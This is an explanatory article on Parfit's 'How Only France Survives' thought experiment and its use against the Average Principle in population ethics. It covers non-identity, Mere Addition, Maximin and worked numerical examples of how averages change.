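# Parfit's "How Only France Survives": average welfare and choices that change who will live

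## What happens in the case, and what was Parfit arguing against?

"How Only France Survives" is a thought experiment in population ethics, the field in which philosophers compare outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, presented it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the case, a disease ends every nation except France. Nobody gains from this, but the average quality of future lives goes up. Parfit used the case to argue against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average.

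### The two futures

In the first future, all nations survive. The world's worst-off people soon have lives well worth living, and the quality of life then keeps rising in one country after another. Every nation has its fair share of resources, but factors such as climate and cultural traditions still leave some nations better off than others. For many centuries, the French are the best off.

In the second future, a new infectious disease makes nearly everyone sterile. French scientists produce an antidote, but only enough for the population of France, so every other nation dies out. The French have a slightly lower quality of life than they would have had in the first future. They get no new art, literature or technology from abroad, and Parfit stipulates that losses like these outweigh any benefits of being alone.

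So the French are slightly worse off, and most of the people whom the disease makes sterile also have worse lives. Average welfare still rises, because billions of people who would have lived in other countries over the following centuries never exist, and all of them would have been worse off than the French are in either future. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that the second future is better.

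Several details of the case rule out distracting considerations. Each nation has its fair share of resources, so nobody can object that the first future is unjust to the poorer ones. Their people would have lives well worth living, so never existing does not spare them bad lives. The French are worse off without them, so they are not a burden on anyone. No one chooses the disease, either. Parfit is asking which outcome would be better, in the sense in which it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had never happened. A principle for ranking outcomes has to rank these two, whatever causes them.

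### Where the case stands in the book

"How Only France Survives" appears in section 143 (pages 420–422) of chapter 19, "The Mere Addition Paradox". Because its two futures contain different people, a reader might expect to find it in chapter 16, where Parfit discusses choices that change who will live. He presents it later because of what he does in the chapters in between.

Part Four of the book, "Future Generations", is about what we owe to people who do not yet exist. In chapter 16 Parfit argues that any large social policy affects who is born, because it changes who meets whom and when they conceive children. One of his examples is a policy called Depletion, which greatly lowers the quality of life in the further future. The people alive then would never have existed without the policy, so if their lives are worth living, it is not worse for any of them. Parfit calls the difficulty of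 explaining what is wrong with a choice that has bad effects but is worse for no one the Non-Identity Problem.

Parfit's partial answer was that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This covers Depletion if the policy does not change the size of the population. It does not cover choices that also change how many people live. The France case is an extreme example, with billions of people in one future and only the French in the other. Parfit wanted a wider principle of beneficence that would solve the Non-Identity Problem and also cover these choices. He did not have one, so he gave it the placeholder name Theory X and spent the next chapters looking for it.

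Two obvious candidates come up in chapter 17:

- **The Average Principle:** the best outcome, if other things are equal, is the one in which people's lives go, on average, best.
- **The Total Principle:** the best outcome, if other things are equal, is the one with the greatest sum of welfare.

On the Total Principle, a population twice as large is better if each life in it is more than half as good. Parfit compares this to how two bottles, each more than half full, hold more milk than one full bottle. Enough doublings lead to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent lives. Parfit found this very hard to accept.

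The Average Principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives barely worth living keep the average low however many there are. It also deals with Depletion. When the same number of people would live either way, a higher average means that the people who live are, on the whole, better off than the people who would have lived instead, and it does not matter that they are different people. The principle was therefore a serious contender for Theory X, and Parfit remarks that some economists had made it true by definition.

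By the end of chapter 18, Parfit had already found one serious fault in the Average Principle. In Hell One, the last ten people in history suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years less a day. The Average Principle implies that Hell Two is better because each person suffers for a day less, even though there is almost a million times as much suffering. A defender could repair this by adding a separate principle that more uncompensated suffering is always bad. Parfit admits on page 416 of the first printing that he has "claimed, but not yet shown" that averaging fails even as one part of such a mixed theory. He tries to show this in section 143. If averaging fails, he says, he still lacks a full solution to the Non-Identity Problem.

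### An average over whom?

Calculating average welfare requires deciding whose lives to count. Parfit considers three answers in section 143, and the France case concerns the last.

Some writers count only the people who are alive after we act when they calculate average welfare. This has the grotesque result that we could improve the world by killing everyone except the best-off. The objection was already familiar when the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, reviewed a collection of essays on obligations to future generations. One of the contributors, L. W. Sumner, had pointed out that killing someone with below-average welfare raises the average, which puts more people below it, and killing them would raise it again. McMahan lists the economist James Meade and the philosophers Robert Nozick and Peter Singer among others who had used the same argument.

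He also reports a reply from one of Parfit's unpublished drafts, that the argument works only if the dead are left out of the calculation, and that there is no good reason to leave them out. Suppose that two people would have lifetime welfare of 80 and 40, an average of 60, and that someone kills the second person halfway through life, when their welfare totals 20. The average among survivors rises to 80, but the average over both lives falls to 50, so an averager who counts everyone, living or dead, has reason to oppose the killing. Parfit still held to this reply in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004), an essay first published in 1986, where he says that his own versions of the principle do not have the absurd implication.

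Counting everyone who ever lives also raises problems, which Parfit illustrates with a story about Adam and Eve. Suppose they have wonderful lives and nobody else ever exists. On the Average Principle, this might be the best possible history. The principle also implies that it would be worse if, in place of Adam and Eve, a billion billion other people lived, each with a life almost as good. Parfit finds that hard to believe but not absurd, since it is a real loss that nobody's life is quite as good as theirs would have been.

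In another version of the case, the billion billion people exist in addition to Adam and Eve. Average welfare is lower than if the couple had lived alone, so the Average Principle implies that this outcome is also worse. But Adam and Eve's lives are just as wonderful, and the other people's lives are nearly as good. Parfit calls this Mere Addition, which means adding people whose lives are worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. He thinks nobody can plausibly claim that lowering the average in this way is bad.

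The same reasoning applies to a single birth. If the ancient Egyptians had a very high quality of life, the average over all of history is higher, and a child born today is more likely to fall below it. On this version of the principle, a couple wondering whether it would be bad to have a child would have reason to consult an Egyptologist. One birth hardly changes an average taken over all of history, but how well the Egyptians lived can still determine whether the birth makes the world slightly better or slightly worse. Parfit objects that the Egyptians' quality of life is irrelevant to that question.

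In his endnotes to the section, Parfit acknowledges McMahan's review, which contains an earlier form of this objection. In McMahan's version, the verdict on having a child depends on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. He allows that a gap in welfare between a child and its contemporaries might matter for reasons of equality, but a gap between people now and people in the remote past hardly seems to. McMahan in turn thanks Parfit for his help and draws on his unpublished work throughout the review.

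McMahan came to discuss the Stone Age because of a practical difficulty, which is that nobody can find out the welfare of everyone who will ever have lived. An averager might therefore count only the people about whom there is reliable information, or only the living people among them. McMahan uses an invented example to show that these two shortcuts can favor opposite choices. A community can add either 100,000 people at welfare level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50. It has information about 10,000 living people and about a million who lived in the recent past, all of them at level 1, and the choice affects none of them.

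| People already in the count | Average after adding 100,000 at level 5 | Average after adding 1,000 at level 50 | Choice with the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living and the recent dead (1,010,000) | 1.36 | 1.05 | The larger group |
| The living only (10,000) | 4.64 | 5.45 | The smaller group |

When the count includes more than a million people at level 1, even 100,000 newcomers are a small minority, and the average depends mostly on how much welfare they add in total. When it includes only 10,000, the larger group of newcomers far outnumbers them and brings the average close to its own level, so adding the few people at 50 gives a higher average. A historian who discovered records of the million dead would thereby reverse the community's decision. McMahan concludes that the shortcuts are arbitrary. Counting everyone who ever lives avoids that arbitrariness, but it makes the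 welfare of Stone Age people relevant to the decision.

### Why Parfit needed France

An averager can still try to avoid these objections by counting everyone who exists now or will exist later. Killing people would then not raise the average by removing them from the count, since they are alive now and would still be counted after their deaths. The Egyptians' welfare would not affect the average because they are already dead.

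Parfit uses the France case against this position. Everyone whose existence is at issue would live in the future, so leaving out the past does not help. The average rises because billions of people are never born, not because anyone is killed. On the Average Principle it would be worse if those people lived, and in Parfit's words this is "simply because the French have even better lives". If the French were no better off than everyone else, the objection to the other nations would disappear, although the lives of the people in those nations would be exactly the same. The case also goes further than Mere Addition, because the French are better off if the other nations exist, whereas Adam and Eve would have been unaffected by the billion billion others.

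Parfit used the idea again in his 1986 essay, with a different nation and without the disease. He writes there that averaging could imply that it would be best if only the Norwegians had children from now on.

In the book, Parfit also draws a consequence for individual births that mirrors the one about Egypt. If people in the distant future will have an extremely high quality of life for many centuries, a child born now is more likely to lower the average of all present and future lives, even if the child's life is well worth living and bad for no one. Parfit replies that whether he should have a child cannot depend on how well people will live in the distant future. An averager might try to exclude the distant future from the count, as the past was excluded. Parfit answers, again referring to McMahan, that this would probably mean drawing an arbitrary line.

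He adds that no such line would remove the main difficulty, because any version of the principle has to cover people whose lives overlap. He illustrates this with his last example, Hell Three. Most people in it have lives much worse than nothing and would kill themselves if they could. The rest are sadistic tyrants who torment them. The tyrants say, truthfully, that if their victims have children, they will make the children suffer slightly less than the parents. On the Average Principle, the victims ought to have these children because that would raise the average, even though the children's lives would also be much worse than nothing.

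Hell Three needs an assumption that Parfit leaves unstated: the tyrants must be very few. If the victims are at −100, their children at −99 and the tyrants at +100, the tyrants' good lives pull the average up, and adding a child at −99 raises it only if fewer than one person in 200 is a tyrant. This is easy to stipulate. Averaging then counts in favour of adding terrible lives, whereas in the France case it only counts against adding good ones. Everyone in Hell Three is alive at the same time, so leaving the past or the distant future out of the average makes no difference.

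Parfit revised the section for a later printing but kept the description of the two futures word for word. He moved one of his two notes crediting McMahan from the passage on Adam and Eve to the passage on Egyptology, closer to the Stone Age objection. He also changed the ending from "I have shown that we should reject this principle" to "We have seen enough to know that we should reject this principle".

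## Would the same people live in both futures?

Parfit describes the French as worse off in the second future. For the French who are alive when the disease strikes, this compares how the same people fare in each future. But a few centuries later, the French in one future are different people from the French in the other, for reasons Parfit set out in chapter 16.

### How events change who is born

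Every person grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. Parfit claims that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. A child they conceived a month later would have been someone else. He allows a month because a child conceived days earlier or later might have grown from the same egg and a different sperm, and he doubts there is an answer to whether that child would have been you. M. A. Roberts argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* that even a split-second delay would very probably result in a different sperm fertilizing the egg, and so in a different person.

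Almost anything that alters people's daily lives can alter the timing of conceptions. Parfit's essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, which preceded the book, gives the example of the British miners' strike of 1974, when television closed down an hour early and this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The children born as a result go on to marry, move house and have children of their own, which changes other people's lives and the timing of other conceptions. Parfit estimates in the book that three centuries after a community chooses between two social policies, nobody living there would have been born whichever policy it chose. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

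Counting ancestors shows why three centuries is long enough. At 25 years to a generation, 300 years is twelve generations, and a family tree has 2^12 = 4,096 places at that distance. The number of distinct people is smaller, because when distant cousins have children, the same ancestor fills several places. Even so, a person alive today depends on every conception from those ancestors' children down to the person's own, which makes 4,095 conceptions if no family lines overlap.

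The same reasoning applies to the future. According to a University of Maryland course handout, *The non-identity problem*, if one couple in 2,000 now conceives slightly differently, almost everyone alive in 300 years will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Counting ancestors alone does not fully support this claim. If the affected couples are scattered at random, a person who would have had 2,048 couples at the top of their family tree has about a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one ancestor, and overlap between family lines lowers that figure. The rest of the effect comes from the new children, who disturb the lives of couples the original change did not touch.

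All of this assumes that nobody could have grown from a different pair of cells. Philosophers call this claim the essentiality of origin, and Parfit calls it the Origin View. He argues that most rival views lead to the same practical result. On one such view, Kant is whoever wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason*, so he could have had different parents. But anyone who thinks he would still have existed if his mother had not conceived a child when she did must also think that someone would still have written the same book. Parfit also considers and rejects the view that each person is a soul with no distinguishing features, so that Kant might have been Parfit without anyone noticing a difference.

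### When a bad choice is worse for no one

Choices differ in how they affect the population. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, a paper that he submitted the day before he died, describes three women whose children may inherit or develop a disease. It kills at the age of forty and has no earlier effects. The women face the three kinds of choice that he had distinguished in the book:

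- **Same People Choice:** Ruth is already pregnant. If she accepts a painless treatment, her child will live to eighty.
- **Same Number Choice:** Clare can conceive a child now who will die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty.
- **Different Number Choice:** Any child of Sarah's will die at forty, so she must choose between having such a child and having none.

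Refusing the treatment would be much worse for Ruth's child, but Clare's refusal to wait would be worse for no one, because her child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. Most people still think Clare ought to wait. Parfit uses Sarah's case to show why this is hard to explain. Whatever Clare does to her child, Sarah also does to hers, and most people think Sarah does nothing wrong. The objection to Clare's choice therefore has to refer to the other child she could have had instead, rather than to any harm to her actual child or violation of that child's rights.

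A whole community can be in Clare's position. In Depletion, a community uses up resources it could have conserved, which makes lives slightly better over the next three centuries but damages the further future. In one version, the later people are still much better off than people are today, so they could hardly claim a right to even more. Yet Parfit thinks the lower quality of life gives the community some moral reason to conserve.

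The Risky Policy has a more dramatic effect. A community buries nuclear waste where there will be no danger of an earthquake for several centuries, and its standard of living is somewhat higher over the next hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people get a disease that kills them at about forty. Their lives were worth living, and they would never have been born under a safer policy. The policy is therefore not worse for them, although it clearly has a terrible effect. Parfit contrasts this with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. Checking the tank would not have changed who was born, so the same people would have lived and escaped the leak.

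Parfit partly answers the Non-Identity Problem with the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose people have a lower quality of life is worse, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Q applies to Depletion. It also explains why Clare should wait and, if the number of people stays the same, what is wrong with the Risky Policy.

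Parfit also asks whether such effects matter less because they are worse for no one. He tests this with two medical programmes, only one of which a society can afford. One would treat women during pregnancy for a condition that handicaps the child. The other would identify women with a temporary condition that has the same effect, and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Either programme would reduce the number of children born with the handicap from 2,000 a year to 1,000. If the society cancels the treatment, some children will have a handicap that it could have cured, whereas the children born with the handicap because the advice was cancelled would never have existed had their parents waited.

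Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, a position he calls the No Difference View. At first he expected most people to agree. By 2017, he had found that many preferred what he called a Two-Tier View, on which there is a moral reason to avoid bad effects even if they are not worse for particular people, but a stronger reason if they are.

### Who exists in each future

Suppose that the two futures in the France case are identical until the disease strikes. The people in them then fall into three groups.

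| Group | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| People already conceived when the disease strikes | They exist | The same people exist, most of them worse off |
| French people of later centuries | They exist and are the best-off people in the world | Different people exist, with slightly worse lives |
| People of later centuries in other nations | Billions exist, with lives well worth living | Nobody exists |

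The French get the antidote, but the disease still disrupts their lives. They lose trade, travel and, before long, any chance of marrying a foreigner. A few children conceived soon after the outbreak might be the same in both futures. Parfit estimates that after three centuries no one would live in both, and in his case the French remain the best-off people for many centuries. Most of the lives being compared therefore belong to people who exist in only one of the futures. Because the futures also contain different numbers of people, Q does not rank them.

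This affects Parfit's remark on page 421 that the existence of the other nations "would be better for the French". A Frenchwoman who is thirty when the disease strikes would have a better life in the first future, with new foreign books and inventions. But a Frenchwoman born four hundred years later in the second future would not have a better life in the first, because she does not exist there. Similarly, a Frenchwoman of the distant first future may benefit from a foreign novel, but the second future does not contain her life without the novel, because she never exists in it.

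Parfit warned against this kind of ambiguity in chapter 16. If a fourteen-year-old girl has a child now, people may say that this is worse for "her child". That is true in the sense that a child she had later would get a better start in life, but it is not worse for the particular child she has now. Parfit compares this to a general who always makes his side the winning side. This shows military skill if he wins his battles, but not if he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. "The French" can likewise mean either particular people or whoever is French at the time.

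Parfit's objection to averaging still holds after the correction, because an average depends on how well people live, not on who they are. The French of later centuries would still have slightly better lives in the first future, though they would be different people. On the No Difference View, the slightly lower quality of French lives in the second future is as bad as if the same people had become worse off. Someone who rejects that view can still object that the Average Principle counts the existence of the other nations as bad even when it is worse for nobody, as in later centuries.

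Parfit later tried out a principle that allows for different people in this way. Beard and Kaczmarek quote it from one of his unpublished drafts in their paper *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. Suppose that everyone in the smaller of two worlds would either exist in the larger one and be better off, or have a better-off counterpart there. On this principle, if everyone else in the larger world has a life clearly worth living, this strongly supports the view that the larger world is better.

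The first future nearly meets these conditions. The living French are better off in it, and the later French of the second future have better-off counterparts, as long as the first future contains at least as many French people. It does not fit the conditions perfectly, because Parfit says only that most of the people the disease makes sterile have worse lives, so some may not. Beard and Kaczmarek also doubt whether he believed the principle.

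### What narrow principles leave out

Many people think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Parfit calls such principles narrow person-affecting principles. On a strong version, one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it would be worse for someone. On a weak version, an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people, but other principles may also count.

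In the France case as Parfit tells it, a narrow principle counts against the second future because the disease makes living people worse off, not because billions of people are never born. If the disease left everyone now alive as well off as before, and the French began to miss foreign art and technology only after all these people had died, the second future would be worse for no one. The strong version would then imply that the second future cannot be worse than the first, and the weak version would give no reason to think that it is.

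People who hold a narrow view can still reject the Average Principle. In the altered case, neither future is worse for anyone, so on the strong version neither is worse than the other. To argue against averaging, Parfit needs to show only that the second future is not better. His readers can accept this without agreeing that the loss of the other nations is bad in itself.

Parfit thought it could be very bad if future people never existed. He imagined everyone choosing to live for a thousand years by a method that makes them unable to have children. They gain, but human history ends when they die. The strong narrow principle implies that this outcome is not worse than a future in which humanity continues, since it is worse for no one. Parfit found this conclusion deeply mistaken, given how much future people might achieve.

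Parfit also argues that the weak version can give badly wrong answers when applied alone, because it counts only effects on people who exist in both outcomes. In one of his examples, Tom has fifty years of pain and Harry has one day of it. In the alternative, Tom never exists, Dick has one day of pain and Harry has two. Only Harry exists in both outcomes, so the principle implies that the alternative is worse because of his extra day. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had considered a narrow principle that also counts lives that are bad for the people who live them, but this leads to contradictions. If either Jack or Jill must exist with a wretched life, each outcome is bad for the person who exists in it, so the principle implies that each outcome is worse than the other.

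### Benefits to people who might not have existed

In the 2017 paper, Parfit tries to explain why such outcomes are bad by appealing to what is good for people. He argues that coming to exist with a life worth living is good for a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Following McMahan, he calls this an existential benefit. The usual objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit replies that fifty years of suffering would be bad for the person who endured them, even though nobody would have been there to enjoy escaping them if that person had never existed. If existence can be bad for someone, he thinks, it can also be good for someone.

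Parfit's Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whether or not they are the same people. For example, Clare's child gets forty years of life, while the other child would have got eighty. This idea had been part of Parfit's thinking since 1984, but in his book of that year he preferred principles like Q, which do not mention benefits to anyone. He later called that preference a bad mistake. He kept the No Difference View but now based it on the claim that existential benefits do as much as any others to make an outcome better.

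These benefits can be added up or averaged, so counting them does not by itself settle the France case. *Reasons and Persons* includes a principle of each kind. Under the Wide Average Person-Affecting Principle, the best outcome is the one that gives people the greatest average benefit. Like the ordinary Average Principle, it favours the second future, and Parfit argues against both in section 143.

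In 2017, Parfit proposed a Wide Dual Principle instead. It says that one outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. The first future benefits people much more in total. Neither future benefits each person more, if that means everyone in it does better than everyone in the other. The French do slightly better in the first future, but the other nations' later members do worse than the French in the second.

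If benefit to each person instead means the average benefit, the second future is in one way better. Parfit thought that much greater benefits to all would outweigh slightly greater benefits to each, so the first future would still be better overall if the other nations were not far behind the French. The answer is less clear if they were far behind. He discussed only outcomes in which everyone is equally well off, and said that inequality was best considered elsewhere. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that he also gave no argument for how to weigh the two kinds of benefit when they conflict.

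## Why does averaging favour the future with only France?

Parfit says that the absence of the other nations would raise the average by far more than the losses to the French and the sterile would lower it, but he gives no figures. Invented numbers can illustrate how an average can rise while nobody's life gets better, though the rise can take a very long time.

### How long the future has to be

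Suppose every generation of the first future contains 1 unit of French people at welfare level 100 and 100 units of other people at level 90. The levels are made up, but the proportions are realistic, since the French are roughly one per cent of the world's population. Average welfare is then (100 + 9,000) / 101, or about 90.1, however many generations there are.

In the second future, the French live at 98 throughout. The other nations have one last generation, and the disease lowers its level from 90 to 80. Over T generations, the French contribute 98T to the total and the others contribute 8,000, so the average is:

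(98T + 8,000) / (T + 100)

This average starts at about 80 and climbs towards 98. It passes 90.1 only in the 128th generation, about 3,200 years after the disease if a generation lasts 25 years. If the last generation of the other nations falls only to 88, the average passes 90.1 in the 27th generation, after about 675 years.

| Generations | Years | First future | Second future, others fall to 80 | Second future, others fall to 88 |
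|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 90.10 | 80.18 | 88.10 |
| 27 | 675 | 90.10 | 83.83 | 90.13 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 90.10 | 85.14 | 90.86 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 90.10 | 90.11 | 93.61 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 90.10 | 94.40 | 96.00 |

The wait is long because the last generation of the other nations is a hundred times the size of a French one. At level 80, its members are about 10.1 points below the first future's average, so their total shortfall is about 1,010, counting a French generation as one unit. Each French generation at 98 makes up only 7.9 of that, so it takes 128 of them to cover it. If the sterile people lost nothing and stayed at 90, two generations would be enough.

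The result depends on how many French people live, and Parfit leaves open whether their numbers would grow. If they spread into the empty countries and numbered 10 units from the second generation on, the averages would cross in the 14th generation, after 350 years.

Other details of the case make the crossing later. In Parfit's first future, the worst-off people only "soon start" to have lives well worth living, so many people alive when the disease strikes may be much worse off than their descendants would be. Suppose the present generation of the other nations would have a welfare level of 50 in the first future and 40 in the second, with the other numbers unchanged. Their better-off descendants soon outnumber them in the first future, but they have no descendants in the second. The crossing then moves to the 629th generation, more than 15,000 years away.

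So Parfit's statement that the average would be higher is true only if the future is long enough or France is larger. He says that the French would be the best-off people "for many centuries", which could mean ten centuries or a hundred. With the original numbers, the Average Principle still favours the first future after ten centuries. This gap in the description only slightly weakens the argument, because Parfit can stipulate as long a future as he needs. If welfare levels stay constant and the surviving French live above the first future's average, the second future's average will eventually be higher.

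The Maryland handout *The non-identity problem* retells the story as "Only Norway Survives" and draws the same conclusion about averaging, also without saying how long the survivors' future lasts. Norway has less than a thousandth of the world's population. If there are 1,000 other people for each Norwegian, and welfare levels are the same as before, the average in the Norway-only future overtakes the average in the other future after 1,253 generations, or more than 31,000 years.

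If the average includes the dead, the second future can take much longer to overtake the first. If 1,000 units of past people at level 40 are added to both of the original futures, the second overtakes only in the 6,396th generation, about 160,000 years from now. Billions of lives at 90 raise an average that includes so many past lives at 40, and the first future contains far more lives at 90. This is an instance of a general result. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if a large enough population is unaffected by our choices, average utilitarianism and many similar theories come to agree with theories that add up a value for each life. The France case is therefore strongest against the version of averaging that Parfit aimed it at, which excludes past people.

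All these calculations pool everyone into a single average, unlike the Sum of Averages View that Kalle Grill defends in *Sum of Averages* (2023).

### A higher average without a better life

In the original example, the second future's average is slightly higher by the 128th generation. Yet the French are two points worse off than in the first future, the last generation of the other nations is ten points worse off, and total welfare is more than 98 per cent lower. The average is higher because the French make up 56 per cent of everyone who lives in the second future, compared with about 1 per cent in the first.

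Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A school's average mark can rise in a year when every pupil does slightly worse, if most of the weaker pupils do not sit the exam. The higher average would not mean that the pupils had learned more.

The missing people's lives need not be much worse than the rest. Suppose the other nations lived at 97 in the first future, so that the average there was about 97.03. The average in the second future approaches 98, so given enough time, the Average Principle would still imply that it is better if those nations die out.

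### Mere Addition

To test whether lowering an average in this way is bad, Parfit compares two simpler outcomes. Outcome A contains one group of people with a very high quality of life. A+ contains an equally large and well-off group, plus a second group whose members are worse off but have lives worth living. Neither group knows the other exists. Parfit suggests thinking of A+ as the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, and of A as a world with nobody in the Americas.

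If everyone in A lives at 100 and A+ adds an equally large group living at 50, the average falls from 100 to 75. The Average Principle therefore implies that A+ is worse than A. But the extra people are a Mere Addition, like the billion billion who join Adam and Eve, and Parfit denies that their existence makes the outcome worse.

Parfit moves the example into the past because a reader might worry about what will happen when the two groups meet. He supposes that A+ was the actual state of the world in the ninth century, so we know what came later and have no consequences to fear. Someone who thinks A+ is worse then has to say it was bad that the worse-off group ever lived.

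The Mere Addition Principle is the claim that Mere Addition never makes an outcome worse. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) points out that Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox and later results like it all rely on some version of this principle.

The France case is harder for averaging than A and A+. Moving from the second future to the first adds good lives, but it also raises the French from 98 to 100 and the present generation of the other nations from 80 to 90. In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Michael Huemer (2008) uses the term "benign addition" for adding people with worthwhile lives while making everyone who was already there better off. In his example, a million people live at 100, and the alternative is that the same million live at 101 and another 99 million live at 1. The average falls from 100 to 2. To keep the average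 from falling, the original million would have to rise to at least 9,901.

Huemer argues that benign addition must be an improvement because everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer the larger one. He adds that this holds whether or not we count the interests of people who exist in only one of the worlds, since the larger world is better for everyone who exists in both and also for the added people, who get lives worth living.

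This argument does not apply directly to France, because the later French people of the second future would never exist in the first future and so have no self-interested reason to prefer the first future. Comparing the two futures requires Parfit's No Difference View.

An averager can also keep their view. Anyone who thinks that adding good lives can make the world worse may think that adding them is sometimes bad enough to outweigh a small benefit to everyone else. But in the France case, they have to say this about lives at a welfare level of 90, when the best-off people are at 100. Huemer's extra people, whom he uses in an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, have lives barely worth living, so a reader who hesitates over his example can still think that the first future is better than the second.

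### Making the worst-off better off by having fewer people

Someone who gives up averaging might still object to A+ because it is unequal. They could appeal to Maximin, the principle that the best outcome is the one in which the worst-off people are best off. The principle comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, although Parfit notes that Rawls, unlike some others, did not apply it to every kind of case. The worst-off people live at 100 in A and at 50 in A+, so Maximin implies that A is better.

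Parfit answers with another version of the France case, in which the loss of the other nations makes the surviving French much worse off, but still better off than the worst-off nation in the first future. Suppose each generation in the first future contains 1 unit of French people at welfare level 100, 90 units of other people at 90 and 10 units in the worst-off nation at 60. In the second future, the French fall to 65. Maximin implies that the second future is better, because 65 is more than 60. The Average Principle does not imply this, since the first future's average is about 87. Parfit finds Maximin's conclusion even more absurd than the original one, because the survivors are now much worse off.

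This version has a flaw as Parfit describes it, because the last generation of the worst-off nation lives in both futures and the disease probably makes its members' lives worse. If their level falls from 60 to 50, it is the lowest in the second future, and Maximin favours the first. Parfit's verdict follows if we compare only the people born after the disease, or if we suppose that the worst-off nation would have declined later. For example, if its present members live at 75, or at 70 when sterile, and its later members would have lived at 60, the lowest level is 60 in the first future and 65 in the second.

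Parfit concludes that even people who accept Maximin should apply it only when the same number of people would exist in each outcome. In those cases, an outcome whose worst-off group is better off must also contain more people who live above the other outcome's lowest level. Suppose ten people exist either way. In one outcome, nine live at 90 and one at 60. In the other, all ten live at 65. Maximin favours the second outcome, in which ten people live above 60 rather than nine. Parfit accepts that this is clearly a good feature, whatever else we think of the choice.

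When two futures contain different numbers of people, the lowest level can also rise because the people who would have been worst off never exist. In the altered France case, 91 units of people in each generation of the first future live above 60, but in later generations of the second future only 1 unit does. The lowest level is higher in the second future only because the worst-off nation is missing. Parfit does not think this makes an outcome better when the missing people would have had lives worth living. In *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, S. Subramanian (2023) uses the phrase "Despotism of the Worst-Off" for cases where the worst-off have too much influence on a comparison between different populations.

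Even when the number of people is fixed, Maximin does not always pick the outcome that is best for the people who end up worst off. In an appendix, Parfit imagines a doctor with three paralysed patients. The doctor can cure Jack and John and leave Bill completely paralysed, or cure Jack and Bill and leave John partly paralysed. Maximin favours the second option, although John, then the worst off, would have done better under the first. Parfit thinks this is the right result, since Bill's paralysis would have been worse than John's. In the altered France case, the French are also the worst-off people in the future that Maximin favours, at least after the last generation of the other nations has died. But nobody gains as Bill does, because the people who would have lived at 60 do not get better lives.

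Other egalitarians, who do not rely on Maximin, might say that A+ has a bad feature, inequality, that A lacks. Parfit agrees that this is a bad feature, but he denies that every way of avoiding it would be an improvement. He compares inequality to suffering. If extra people have lives that are worth living but include some pain, it would be better if they felt less pain, but not if they had never existed, even though that would also mean less pain in the world.

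The same reply applies to the inequality between nations in the first future. It would be better if people in the other nations lived as well as the French, but never being born would not make anything better for them.

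## Can averaging be defended or repaired?

Readers may dislike the future in which only France survives because every other culture disappears, not because billions of people are never born. If so, the case is weaker evidence against averaging than Parfit thought.

### A smaller world that keeps its variety

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who teaches the case as "Only Norway Survives", raises this possibility at the end of his handout, *The non-identity problem*, and offers what he thinks is a better test. Suppose the world's population had stopped growing 200 years ago, but technology had still advanced as it did. Far fewer people would be alive today, human life would be as rich and varied as it is now, and everyone would be rather better off in many respects. He asks whether that would have been a better outcome.

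Someone who answers yes need not accept averaging. In the test, unlike in the France case, the cultures survive and the people who live are better off than people are now. In the France case, the survivors are slightly worse off. A reader could prefer the smaller world because life in it is better, without thinking that good lives are bad for the world whenever they lower the average.

A closer test would keep every culture but make nobody better off. Suppose each culture has equal numbers of people at welfare levels 100 and 90, for an average of 95. In a smaller world, each culture has only its better-off half, whose welfare is 98 rather than 100 because fewer people write books and invent things, so the average is three points higher. Parfit's objection still applies, because the people at 90 would have had good lives, and on the Average Principle their existence would be bad only because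 other people's lives are better.

An averager can also point to the words "if other things are equal" in the principle. Lost variety makes other things unequal, so the second future could be worse overall despite its higher average. But the absence of billions of good lives would still count as an improvement, which the cultural loss would have to outweigh. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, suggests separating the value of well-being from that of culture by imagining that exact copies of existing lives are added. The copies would bring more well-being but hardly any new culture, so anyone who values them less than unique lives must care about something besides well-being.

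### Accepting the verdict

A few writers defend averaging outright. Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, acknowledges a near consensus that the view is absurd, but argues that we should endorse it as our theory of population ethics. He also observes that seemingly every theory in the field has unpalatable implications. If so, the France case cannot settle the matter until we know what the alternatives imply.

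The economist John Quiggin defends averaging as a guide for families and governments. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), he compares a group that has an additional child with the same group if the child is never born. He argues that the child counts equally with everyone else if it is born, but that it makes no sense to give weight to a hypothetical person. In his view, the group should stay small when everyone in the smaller group would be better off than everyone in the larger one. He concludes that the best social order is the one with the highest average welfare.

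That conclusion is stronger than the reasoning behind it supports. Suppose two parents have a welfare level of 80 and would stay at 80 if they had a child whose level would be 70. The average would fall to about 77, so averaging counts against the birth even though neither parent is worse off. In the France case, people already alive are even better off if the other nations continue.

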